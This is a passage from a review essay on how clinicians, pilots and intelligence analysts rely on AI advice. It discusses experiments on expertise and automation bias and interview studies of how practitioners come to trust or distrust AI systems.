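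General familiarity with computers or AI may also matter less than experience with the particular system. Knowing that AI systems make mistakes does not help much in deciding whether a particular answer is wrong. Layton and colleagues found no apparent link between pilots' previous use of computers and their performance. The quiz teams started with no information about their agents and improved by watching them.

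### What random assignment can and cannot establish

These experiments can show cause. Which planning system a pilot used and whether a person's AI withheld advice were decided at random, so differences between those groups are probably due to the systems. But people were not randomly assigned to be tutors or national security professionals. When experts and novices respond differently, the cause could be their skill, or it could be their age, confidence or reasons for taking part. These experiments are therefore better evidence of how a design affects experts than of the effects of expertise.

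The stakes were also low. A pilot in a simulator was in no danger, and the top three teams in each quiz tournament won between $50 and $150. People might check advice more carefully when a mistake could kill someone, or they might follow it because they could share the blame. The experiments don't show which is more likely.

A more serious limitation is that participants usually could not investigate. A tutor saw a few lines of text and could not ask what the student had done before. Someone choosing a retirement plan could not call the provider. Participants therefore had little chance to find facts that the machine lacked, like the broken leg in Meehl's example.

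Researchers could add such facts without giving up experimental control. They could let participants request further evidence, plant evidence that contradicts the AI in a known share of cases, and record who asks for it. This would show whether experts reject advice because they have found contrary evidence or only because they are sure of themselves. Layton and colleagues used an early version of this approach, letting pilots call up wind, radar and forecasts before choosing a route.

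## Experiments on expertise and AI advice in medicine

The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 45 studies of AI advice for clinicians. Expertise was the most studied factor, examined in 34 of them. Nine studies found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts to a similar degree, two found that it helped experts more, and six found that it helped non-experts more. Ten studies looked at whether clinicians followed the advice. Five found that experts followed it less often than non-experts, and the other five found no clear relationship between expertise and following the advice.

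The tally suggests that non-experts often gain more, but it can't show how much more. Each study counts once, whatever its size, and a study too small to detect a difference goes into the "similar" group. Suppose that AI raises non-experts' accuracy by ten percentage points and experts' by five, on average, and that individual gains vary around those averages with a standard deviation of ten points. A study with 20 people in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about a third of the time, so we would expect about six out of nine such studies to report that both groups benefited alike.

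A study can also be counted as showing a similar benefit when it found no benefit. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave doctors access to a chatbot and found no significant improvement, yet their trial is among the nine. The counts also depend on judgement. The review's preprint, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025), counted four studies in which experts followed advice less and seven with no clear relationship. The published version, which also covers 45 studies, counted five of each.

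Non-experts can gain more from AI advice than experts do, even if both use it in the same way, because non-experts have more mistakes to correct. For example, a junior doctor might get 60 of 100 cases right and a senior doctor 85, while an AI has the right answer to nine in ten of the cases each doctor gets wrong. If both doctors adopt its answer half the time, the junior corrects 18 mistakes and the senior about seven. Only 13 of the 45 studies separated clinicians' responses to right and wrong advice.

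### Nurses and a misleading risk score

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment similar to the case of a nurse whose judgement conflicts with a ward's warning system. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

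Everyone could see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Some cases had no AI support. In others, the AI gave a percentage for how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, marked the data relevant to the patient's condition, or did both.

When the AI's predictions were most correct, participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI. When its predictions were most misleading, they performed 96% to 120% worse. A loss of more than 100% makes sense if performance means the difference between how concerned people are about emergencies and about stable patients. For example, if someone's average concern rating is 7 for emergencies and 4 for stable patients, the difference is 3 points. A 120% loss would change it to −0.6, meaning that this person was slightly more concerned about the stable patients. Morey and colleagues do report that participants consistently mistook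 emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

People handled some of these cases easily without AI. The algorithm was weak where the participants were strong, so in principle each could have covered for the other, but the algorithm's wrong predictions cancelled out the participants' advantage.

The marked data did little to prevent this. Adding them to a prediction made no significant difference, and the effect of marked data alone was similar to that of predictions but weaker. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and people followed it even when the marked data did not support it. Follow-up analyses by Morey and colleagues suggest that the prediction changed how participants interpreted the patient, and that they could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. In terms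 of the data/frame theory, the red bar seems to have supplied the frame. Morey and colleagues think participants had neither stopped trying nor deliberately left the decision to the AI.

This is good evidence about nursing students but weak evidence about expertise. Morey and colleagues write about "human experts", but 97% of the participants were students, mostly undergraduates. Twelve nurses judged ten cases each, which gives 120 judgements, or about 30 for each form of support if these were evenly spread. Only some of those involved a badly misleading prediction. The analysis allowed for differences in clinical experience, but that does not test whether experience protects people against misleading predictions. A nursing licence also does not show that someone is good at spotting deterioration. The participants worked from a screen, so they could not notice that a patient looked greyer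 than an hour earlier.

The researchers call their method joint activity testing. They choose cases that range from easy to hard for the AI, have people work through them with and without the AI, and plot how well the people and the AI perform together as the cases get harder. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* explains that the graphs are meant to show "brittleness", the point at which performance collapses. It also says that testers can extrapolate to conditions they have not tried. This seems optimistic, because a collapse may begin just beyond the hardest case in the test.

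The researchers derive two minimum requirements from the nursing results, according to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025). Evaluators should test people and AI together, and across the full range of the AI's performance, from strong to weak.

An average can hide the harm done by misleading predictions. Suppose that every prediction is either very good and improves performance by 60%, or very misleading and worsens it by 108% (the midpoints of the two ranges). An AI that misled people in one case out of ten would still improve average performance by 43%, and the average would turn negative only if it misled them in more than about 36% of cases. A hospital that looked only at the average would buy the system without learning that staff could not catch its failures. The hospital would also need to know how often each kind of prediction occurs on a real ward, which the range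 of cases in such a test does not show.

### Professors and residents reading ear images

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, October 2026) compared how three professors of otology (the medicine of the ear), five senior residents and five junior residents diagnosed 100 images of eardrums. Each image showed a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. The doctors first worked alone. Three months later they read the same images in a new order, with an AI's diagnosis on the screen but no explanation or confidence score.

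The AI was right about 95 of the 100 images, so the last two rows of the table can be calculated from the published counts, although some figures can only be given as a range.

| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Right with AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |
| Accepted the AI's diagnosis when it differed from their first | 65.8% (50 of 76) | 84.0% (157 of 187) | 79.7% (188 of 236) |
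| Right after accepting | 96.0% | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Right after rejecting | 42.3% (11 of 26) | 46.7% (14 of 30) | 16.7% (8 of 48) |
| Wrong in the end, AI right | 27 of 285 (9%) | 20–23 of 475 (4–5%) | 50–52 of 475 (11%) |
| Wrong in the end, AI wrong | 4 of 15 (27%) | 8–11 of 25 (32–44%) | 15–17 of 25 (60–68%) |

The professors were the most independent, rejecting the AI's diagnosis about twice as often as the senior residents did. Independence is different from discrimination, which means rejecting wrong advice and accepting right advice. The professors' rejections were wrong more often than right, and no more accurate than those of the senior residents. The professors made the fewest errors when the AI was wrong, but about twice as many as the senior residents when it was right. Because the AI was nearly always right, the senior residents were more accurate overall.

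The professors had some ability to tell when the AI was wrong. It was wrong in at most 15 of the 76 readings where it differed from a professor's first diagnosis. The professors rejected its diagnosis in 26 of those readings and were right to do so in 11, whereas rejecting 26 at random would have been right about five times. But they rejected its diagnoses too readily for an AI this accurate. If they had accepted its diagnosis in all 76 readings, they would have got 61 to 63 right instead of 59.

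Most of the gap between the professors and the AI came instead from professors giving wrong diagnoses for images they had first diagnosed correctly. In at least 12 readings, a professor whose first diagnosis was right and matched the AI's gave a wrong one three months later, with the right one on the screen. Yi and colleagues attributed such changes to ordinary variation between readings. Goldberg found the same kind of inconsistency in clinical psychologists, and here the AI's advice did not remove it. The doctors had up to a minute for each image but spent a median of three seconds, so they may not have given the AI's diagnosis much thought.

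People can accept a lot of AI advice without being good at telling good advice from bad. The junior residents accepted nearly 80% of it, and when they didn't accept it, they were right only one time in six. They still gained the most from the AI, improving by 32 percentage points, because they had started with so many errors.

These results bear on the scoping review's suggestion that clinicians' trust in AI may be roughly appropriate at the level of groups, because experts trust it less and also need it less. The review quotes a 2020 skin cancer study's advice that confident experts should ignore AI or not use it at all. That could be right if the experts are more accurate than the AI, but the professors were right 79% of the time without help and the AI 95%. The professors needed the AI's advice less than the residents did, but they still used it too little.

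However, the comparison between ranks is shaky. There were only three professors, the AI was wrong about only five images, and the statistical tests did not allow for differences between individual doctors. Everyone used the AI in the second session, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The standard for a right answer may also have put the professors at a disadvantage. Two otologists labelled both the images that trained the AI and the images in the test, and the researchers kept only those on which the two agreed. The AI had therefore learned the otologists' way of telling a dull eardrum from one with fluid behind it, and a professor who told them apart differently would be marked wrong.

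The doctors rarely came near the one-minute limit, so the study provides little evidence about time pressure. In an experiment described in the scoping review, a time limit made clinicians less accurate when they worked alone. With AI, they did as well as clinicians who had no limit, because they relied on its advice. This suggests that hurried clinicians do use AI advice when they have it.

### Experience without greater accuracy

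In the ear study, senior doctors were much more accurate than junior ones before they saw any advice. Such a large gap is less common in these experiments than one might expect.

Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied doctors who look for early cancer in people with Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet. Four experts and 18 non-experts judged videos with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious areas. Pathologists had confirmed every diagnosis from tissue, which is a better standard than agreement between two colleagues. Roser and colleagues report that experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI supported it (p = 0.042).

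| First diagnosis and AI advice | What the doctor did | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and AI right | Changed to a wrong diagnosis | 5 of 183 (3%) | 6 of 457 (1%) |
| Wrong, and AI right | Corrected the diagnosis | 16 of 57 (28%) | 70 of 183 (38%) |
| Right, and AI wrong | Changed to a wrong diagnosis | 5 of 18 (28%) | 15 of 52 (29%) |

The result about experts rests on five decisions by four people. The p-value matches a test restricted to cases where the AI was right and the doctor changed the diagnosis. In those cases, 5 of the experts' 21 changes were for the worse, compared with 6 of the non-experts' 76. If we count all the right diagnoses that each group could have abandoned, the difference could easily be due to chance (p of about 0.2). This evidence is too weak to conclude that experts resist AI out of pride.

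The last row matters more for safety. When the AI was wrong, experts abandoned a correct diagnosis at almost the same rate as non-experts. The counts are too small to rule out a moderate difference, but there is no sign that expertise protected against wrong advice.

One reason may be that the experts were not much better at the task. Before seeing the AI's advice, they were right in 71% of their decisions and the non-experts in 68%. Both groups were experienced, with an average of 15 years of practice for the experts and 10 for the non-experts. The experts were more confident than the non-experts whether or not the AI was right. In interviews afterwards, doctors often could not say why they had ignored the AI, except that it "did not feel right". Such a feeling could come from actually recognizing a pattern, but in this study it often led doctors to keep a wrong diagnosis.

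*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 223 German dermatologists in which years of experience made little difference to accuracy. The dermatologists rated 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant, saw a simulated AI's rating and could then change their own. Without advice, those with more than five years of experience were right 64.1% of the time, and those with less were right 63.5% of the time. The AI was right in 19 of the 24 cases (79%), and the dermatologists knew its overall accuracy. Their accuracy still improved by only about one percentage point after they saw its ratings, with no significant difference between the two groups.

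When a dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, the dermatologist switched to the right answer in only 10% of cases. When the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist lost the right answer in 14% of cases. So wrong advice changed minds at least as often as right advice. The scoring somewhat exaggerates the effect of wrong advice relative to right advice, because it counted ratings near the middle of the scale as wrong. A dermatologist could lose a right answer by moving from "probably benign" to "unsure", while one who started out wrong often had to cross the whole middle of the scale to gain one.

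More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less, and so adopted less of its advice, whether it was right or wrong. The effect was small, at roughly 0.1 percentage points per year of experience. There was no sign that experience made them better at telling good advice from bad.

Research on mammography had already found that skill can have different effects from years of practice. Povyakalo and colleagues (2013) reanalysed an experiment with an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and classified readers by how well they told cancers from healthy tissue. The software helped weaker readers find relatively easy cancers but made the best readers more likely to miss difficult ones. An average over all readers would have hidden both effects.

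*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists simulated AI advice on 50 mammograms. To build trust, the advice was right for the first ten mammograms. It was wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the advice was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

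This is the best evidence among these studies that experience offers some protection against wrong advice. The protection seems limited, since the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The three groups were almost equally accurate to begin with, so the most experienced group's advantage did not come from reading mammograms better. They may have been better at noticing suspicious suggestions, or paid less attention to all suggestions. We can't tell which, because these figures cover only the mammograms for which the advice was wrong.

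### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

In most of these experiments, clinicians found out whether they had been right only after they had finished, if at all. Kahneman and Klein would not expect anyone to learn where an AI is weak under such conditions. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians immediate feedback.

The physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without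 it.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled barely sensitive | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: judged effectiveness (0–100) | 69.5 | 51 | 50 for both |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: judged effectiveness (0–100) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The labels affected the evidence that the physicians collected. In the second experiment, a typical physician treated about 23 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive, and about 16 of those treated recovered. The same physician treated only 11 of the other 30, and about eight recovered. The drug seemed to have cured twice as many people in the first group only because the physician had given it to twice as many. To discover the error, physicians had to compare recovery rates with and without the drug, but those who followed the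 labels left few patients untreated in the group labelled highly sensitive, where they most needed that comparison.

The physicians had some reason to believe the labels. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With so few patients, the two recovery rates could easily differ by 14 percentage points by chance, so the evidence could not rule out a modest difference in sensitivity. Nobody had told the physicians that the AI was untested, and Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it might be sensible when people know nothing else about a disease. But these reasons do not justify the belief that a useless drug was moderately or highly effective, because 60 patients were enough to see that it had no such effect.

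The results can't show how expertise affects learning, because the disease was invented and the physicians had no relevant knowledge. An earlier experiment by the same group found the same pattern among the public. That experiment did not attribute the labels to an AI, so the effect may come from trusting any official-looking classification. Physicians' attitudes to AI did not detectably affect how often they gave the drug.

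Still, the study adds a condition to those that Kahneman and Klein set for learning from feedback. The physicians got quick, clear feedback, but the advice influenced which cases they got it on. The quiz players who learned to choose between AI teammates did not have this problem, because they heard the correct answer whichever teammate they believed. A ward is more like the drug experiment. If nurses examine only patients with high risk scores, most of the deteriorating patients they find will be in that group, and the score will seem better than it is.

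### Doctors with language models

Most of the experiments so far used AI that gives a single label or number. A language model can discuss a case, and doctors might find it easier to judge advice that comes with reasons. Only three of the 45 studies in the scoping review used language models.

The best-known early trial is by Goh and colleagues. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors, 26 fully qualified and 24 in training, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Doctors with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, not noticeably better than the 74% for those with only conventional resources, even though the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group. The models have improved a great deal since then, so doctors now lose more by leaving good advice unused.

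More recent trials have found larger gains. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors conduct 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose conditions were deliberately hard to diagnose. In a randomly selected subset, an assistant based on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, which included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, after adjustment for differences between doctors and cases. One author works for the company that makes the assistant, but the three doctors who marked the diagnoses did not know which consultations had used it.

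The doctors who did worst without the assistant seemed to gain most from it. The lowest quarter improved by about 35 percentage points and the next quarter by about 11, while the top half showed no clear change. This comparison has the advantage of using tested performance instead of years of service. But the researchers measured ability from the same unassisted consultations they used to calculate the gain. A good doctor who happened to draw unusually hard cases without the assistant would look weak at first and then seem to improve with its help. Some of the pattern is probably real, since weaker doctors have more errors to correct, but 35 points is likely too high. The researchers treat the pattern as a hypothesis.

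The evidence on seniority is less clear. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, a study of 42 orthopaedic doctors, found no significant difference between intermediate and senior doctors in how much a language model helped them (p = 0.10). Its authors warn against reading this as equal benefit, because the study included no junior doctors and may have been too small to detect a difference. A simple tally of studies would still count it as showing similar benefit.

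Researchers have planted errors in a model's answers to learn how doctors handle its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which some physicians received advice containing errors and others received error-free advice. All of them had training in AI and could choose whether to consult the model. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, identifies the model as ChatGPT-4o. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those who received errors scored about 14 percentage points lower. The gap was 18.3 points for the diagnosis that physicians ranked first.

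AI-Rx describes this as a loss "from AI exposure", which is misleading because both groups had the AI. The gap shows how much worse wrong advice is than right advice. Some of it may reflect the second group's lack of correct advice rather than harm from the errors, but the trial would have needed a group without AI to separate the two. The trial does show that physicians with AI training did not catch enough of the errors to close the gap, though it cannot show whether the training helped, since everyone had it.

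Doctors may also find it hard to recover from a model's mistakes even when they can read its reasoning. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who saw a misleading answer often kept their original diagnosis or did worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimates were extremely imprecise, so only their direction is informative. The doctors tended to rate the misleading answers as neutral or poor, which suggests that doctors can doubt an answer without being able to find a better one.

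Researchers can easily overestimate reliance on wrong advice, because doctors sometimes make the same mistake without seeing the advice. In the family doctors' consultations, the assistant's leading suggestions were wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see them, and in 29 of these (57%) the doctor's first diagnosis matched one of the wrong suggestions. The assistant also ran in the background of the other consultations, where doctors could not see it. It was wrong in 47 of those, and the doctor made the same mistake in 19 (40%).

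So most of the errors that look like over-reliance would probably have occurred without any advice, because the doctors and the model were prone to err on the same cases. The remaining difference of about 17 percentage points could be due to chance (p = 0.09), though it is in the direction we would expect if doctors adopted some of the wrong suggestions.

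## Interviews and surveys on how practitioners come to trust or distrust AI

In most experiments, people spend an hour or two with an unfamiliar system. People who use a system at work have months to learn how it behaves, can ask colleagues about it and can sometimes stop using it. To find out how these people view the AI they use, researchers have interviewed them with NDM methods, asking about incidents with a system just as earlier interviewers asked about fires.

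### Incidents from intelligence work

In *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, Dorton and Harper (2022) interviewed people who collect, analyse or use intelligence. They used the critical incident technique, which dates from 1954 and is related to the critical decision method. Each person chose an AI system from their own work and described an event that had made them gain or lose trust in it. The 29 participants described 30 incidents in total.

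The researchers checked each story against a list of possible factors. The most common were performance and explainability, meaning whether the person could understand what the system was doing and why. Most incidents involved at least two factors.

An early account of the project, by Dorton and Harper, in *Trustable AI*, breaks down nine stories from naval intelligence:

| Factor | Stories of gained trust (4) | Stories of lost trust (5) |
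|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 3 | 5 |
| Usefulness for the task | 3 | 3 |
| Endorsement by others | 2 | 0 |
| Errors and false alarms | 0 | 3 |
| Predictability | 0 | 0 |

Nine stories are too few to rank the factors, and the counts depend partly on which stories people choose to tell. People are more likely to remember a false alarm than a year without one, so a lack of errors may help people gain trust even though nobody mentioned errors when describing how they gained it. Dorton and Harper suggest that people may describe a lack of errors as usefulness or reliability.

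One of the incidents happened off the coast of Virginia, on an aircraft carrier preparing for deployment. A watch supervisor came back from a short break to find that a junior member of the watch had reported an airborne threat. The tactical action officer, who had received the report, nearly sent the whole crew to battle stations, but then realised that the threat could not be there, given the ship's location, the distance and other intelligence about where the threat was.

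The system's designers had programmed it to label every contact as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out. The junior watchstander didn't know this, and the display gave no reasons for the label, so the watchstander mistook the worst case for the system's best estimate. The officer caught the mistake using knowledge from outside the system. This fits the suggestion that experts need an independent view of the situation. However, it is only one story, and a less experienced officer might have acted on the report.

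The incident also damaged trust between people. The officer stopped trusting the watchstander, the supervisor and their whole section, and they needed nearly half the deployment to regain that trust. The watchstander became afraid to make decisive calls. Dorton and Harper point out that the officer might then have hesitated over a report of a real threat, so the machine's wrong advice could have led the officer to rely too little on a person's correct advice.

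This happened several years before 2021, and the system seems to have followed a fixed rule. Many of today's systems work very differently, but the same misunderstanding can arise with any that are designed to favor false alarms over missed threats.

### Why trust is a poor guide to accuracy

In several incidents, people's trust rose or fell for reasons that had little to do with whether the system was right. Dorton and Stanley (2024) collected many such reasons in *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)*. They combined eight new interviews, mostly about defence and aviation, with the earlier incidents and 30 public reports of AI failures. From this material they wrote 53 sets of questions for developers.

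Users of one mapping tool lost trust in it even though they believed its results were correct. The tool coloured areas red, yellow and green, and nobody knew whether red meant to stay away or only to be more alert. Physicians lost trust in a clinical reasoning system because they found its output unintuitive, though the person who described this thought the system might have been "working better than it seemed".

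Other people trusted systems that made many errors, sometimes for good reasons. One intelligence analyst came to trust a tool that raised many false alarms because there was far too much data to search by hand, so the analyst "had nothing to lose by using the tool". Another gained confidence because the algorithm's results were imperfect in a consistent way, which let users test whether it was working. Less sensibly, some people returned to a system after a long break and trusted it because they assumed, without evidence, that its developers had fixed the old failures.

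The interviewers asked people to rate their trust before the incident, after it and at the time of the interview, on a scale where 10 means assuming everything the AI does is correct. If a rating falls from 8 to 3, we still don't know whether the person rejected the system's next recommendation, or whether rejecting it would have been a mistake.

The interviewers did ask how the incident had changed the person's behaviour, which comes closer to measuring reliance. The answers still depend on memory, and Mosier and colleagues found that pilots "remembered" cues that had never appeared. The collection is good evidence that a given problem has happened at least once, but Dorton and Stanley make no claims about how common each problem is, because they agreed on their findings through discussion and did not code the incidents independently.

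### The part that other people play

In *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Dorton (2022) re-examined the 30 intelligence incidents and found 27 ways in which someone else's dealings with the system had changed the user's trust. Some incidents contained more than one, so other people did not necessarily matter in 27 of the 30. Researchers usually treat trust in AI as a relationship between one user and one machine, which did not fit these incidents well.

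Seventeen of the 27 concerned things that happened before the person used the system. In ten, trust depended on whether users or subject experts had helped to develop the system. In the other seven, it depended on who had prepared the data. One participant lost trust after learning how analysts had labelled the examples used to train a model. Some of the analysts were inexperienced, and they had to label every example even when they didn't know what it was.

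One of these two kinds of reason is better than the other. Experts can help to build a system that works badly, so their involvement is weak evidence that it is accurate. But someone who knows that the analysts had to guess at unclear examples has reason to expect errors on unclear cases in particular. This could help them override the advice where it is weak and follow it elsewhere. Dorton accepts that bad training data may simply be a sign of poor performance, which existing accounts of trust already cover.

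Seven more of the 27 arose while people were using the system. In four, someone not using the AI confirmed or disputed its output, and in two, the participant worried that colleagues could no longer recognise its errors. In the seventh, technical help was across the hallway.

The remaining three came after use. In one of them, the expert trusted the tool and understood what it was for, but had lost trust in how others used it. The tool gave quick estimates, while the expert's team needed a month or more to find the actual answer. Newer users passed the estimates to their superiors as fact. When the team's answer differed, the expert had to tell colleagues to tell their bosses that they had been wrong.

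*Systemic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a case study by Dorton and colleagues with submariners, develops this into the idea of systemic trust. A person's trust in AI, in this account, depends on the people, the technology, the work and how they affect one another. Barrett-Taylor and Byrne take a similar position in *A Relational Approach to Trust-Building*, describing military AI as a "socio-technical object" and not a single actor.

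The carrier incident is easier to understand this way, since a whole section lost its reputation over one badly explained setting. But an account in which everything can affect trust is hard to test. In his 2022 paper, Dorton writes trust as a function of the usual factors plus a term for each thing that other people do, without estimating how much any of them matters. He calls this "likely a grossly oversimplified representation". To make predictions from the theory, researchers would have to know which change would matter most, for example whether submariners would trust a sonar aid more after better training or after a respected colleague had endorsed it.

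*What's Informing Trust and Adoption?* (2026) questions whether the rationalistic approach common in defence is the right way to bring AI into an organisation, and whether current cognitive models can support adoption by experts. It argues for studying adoption in the places where people use AI. The RPD model may not be enough on its own, because it explains how a commander settles on an action within a minute. A crew may take months to accept or abandon a tool, and the outcome may depend on colleagues' opinions and the quality of technical support.

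Observing people at work avoids some of the problems of relying on memory. Procter and Rouncefield are observing UK air traffic controllers to learn how they handle trust in their existing tools. In *Trustworthy AI* (2025), Procter and Rouncefield argue that research on trustworthy AI usually overlooks these everyday practices.

### What emergency workers would hand over

Practitioners can also say in advance which parts of their work they would give to AI. For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 US emergency medical clinicians in the summer of 2025. They asked each one to imagine an AI assistant and say what it should do and never do.

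The clinicians were mostly willing to hand over recording and calculation. They suggested that AI could transcribe conversations, log the time of each treatment, track the steps in a protocol, calculate doses and help write the report. They also thought it could help with tasks that require judgement, such as interpreting heart tracings, supporting a diagnosis and checking their work for mistakes.

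The practitioners wanted to keep making the final decision and assessing the patient and the scene themselves. Thirteen of the 25 said that AI lacks the judgement, empathy or feel for a situation that the work requires. Eleven worried about losing their autonomy, including a paramedic who said that without the thinking, "we're just bodies that move other bodies around".

| Concern | Clinicians who raised it (of 25) |
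|---|---|
| Inaccurate or invented answers | 19 |
| More mental load or disrupted attention | 15 |
| Handling of sensitive patient data | 13 |
| Errors caused by wrong or badly entered data | 10 |
| Legal blame when the AI is wrong | 9 |
| Biased data, such as heart attack signs studied mainly in men | 9 |
| Over-reliance and loss of skill | 9 |
| Unreliable connections or equipment | 7 |

These numbers show how many people raised a subject in conversation, so the 16 who did not mention legal blame may worry about it too. Most of the concerns were predictions, since only six of the clinicians used AI in their emergency work, for tasks such as writing reports and looking things up. The clinicians were not all experts, as twelve held the basic certificate and averaged 2.4 years' experience, while the nine paramedics averaged 14 years.

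The clinicians' best argument for keeping the decision is that the information sent to them can be unreliable. Nineteen of them described how facts get distorted on the way from the caller through the dispatcher to the crew. In one city's system, the same category covers an injured toe and an amputation. A clinician there had several times answered a call for abdominal pain and found a patient in cardiac arrest. An AI working from the dispatcher's notes would start with the same mistake. The crew would see the mistake on arrival, which is as good a reason to override the AI as the professor's broken leg.

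The argument from intuition is weaker. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition include good feedback as well as experience, but the clinicians said that only some crews discuss a call afterwards. A paramedic with a strong feeling about a patient may therefore never have learned how often such feelings were right.

The interviews also suggest that practitioners find advice hard to accept for reasons beyond a lack of explanation. One paramedic said that if a partner's attitude changes during a call, "you don't have to know why" and should go along with it. Partners have usually had the same training and are looking at the same patient. The same paramedic had once wanted to call a helicopter for a critical patient in a remote area, but a colleague who had not yet arrived and was hearing the findings second-hand said no. The paramedic put the dispute down partly to a lack of trust.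 Like the colleague's advice, AI advice in the field would often come from a source that had not seen the patient.

People may also be wrong about which tasks they can safely give to AI. *A Cognitive Engineering Approach to Capture the Context of Decision Making* is a cognitive task analysis of police emergency call handlers that starts from their work rather than from a list of things AI could do. The researchers mapped how expert call handlers work and what they know, then examined which mental effort improves performance and which is only a burden. They used the results to propose points where AI might help.

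Their reason for the middle step is that people sometimes notice useful things while doing tedious work. A call handler typing a summary, for example, might realize that the caller has given two different addresses. If software wrote the summary, the call handler would save effort but might miss the contradiction. The medical clinicians might also miss things if they handed over transcription and report-writing, as they were happy to do. Asking them cannot settle whether this happens, but comparing how many such contradictions people catch with and without the software could.

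### Pilots who move to uncrewed aircraft

Experience in an older version of a job may change how people see the automated version. *Exploring the relationship between operator experience, propensity to trust automation* (Grindley, Cherrett and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38 operators of uncrewed aircraft, some of whom had also flown aircraft from the cockpit. Those with at least 100 hours of cockpit flying rated the uncrewed systems as significantly less trustworthy than those with fewer hours did, though they were no more or less inclined to trust automation in general.

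The experienced group's doubts seem to be specific to these aircraft. Its members may have noticed real weaknesses, or they may have been comparing the systems with the crewed aircraft they were used to. A survey of opinions can't show which, because it contains no record of how often the systems failed. With 38 people, it could also have missed a modest difference in general attitudes. And 100 hours is little experience to count as expertise, far less than that of the airline pilots whom Layton and colleagues tested.

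An incident in Dorton and Stanley's collection suggests that knowing how the AI works may matter more than experience in the domain. A senior operator of uncrewed aircraft lost trust in the flight software after recognising that its behaviour was a safety problem. Less experienced operators saw the same behaviour and were comfortable with it. The senior operator thought that the others did not understand deeply enough how the software charted a flight path. Years of flying would not necessarily provide that understanding.

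### How practitioners check advice

Few people in these studies accepted or rejected a system outright. Many had worked out their own ways of testing it, and experiments don't usually allow most of these methods.

Some practitioners check an AI system's output against the raw data. When the designers of a new military display added AI, they removed the original signals. This angered many users, who had relied on small traces in the signals to notice things the computer had not reacted to. The designers later put the signals back. In another team, people who had lost trust in a system began to inspect every line of data before running it, which took a lot of work.

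Users can also test a system on something they already know. Some intelligence analysts changed one input and checked whether the output responded as it should. One reviewer asked for this test so often that analysts learned to include the result in their briefings. The test can reveal that a system is broken, but a system that passes may still be wrong about the case at hand.

A third check is to ask somebody else. One participant's trust rose when a separate intelligence unit confirmed that a threat identified by the AI was in the area. Such agreement means less if the AI and the unit relied on the same report. The people consulted can also be wrong, as in another incident where outside analysts said that the AI's output must be inaccurate and it turned out to be right.

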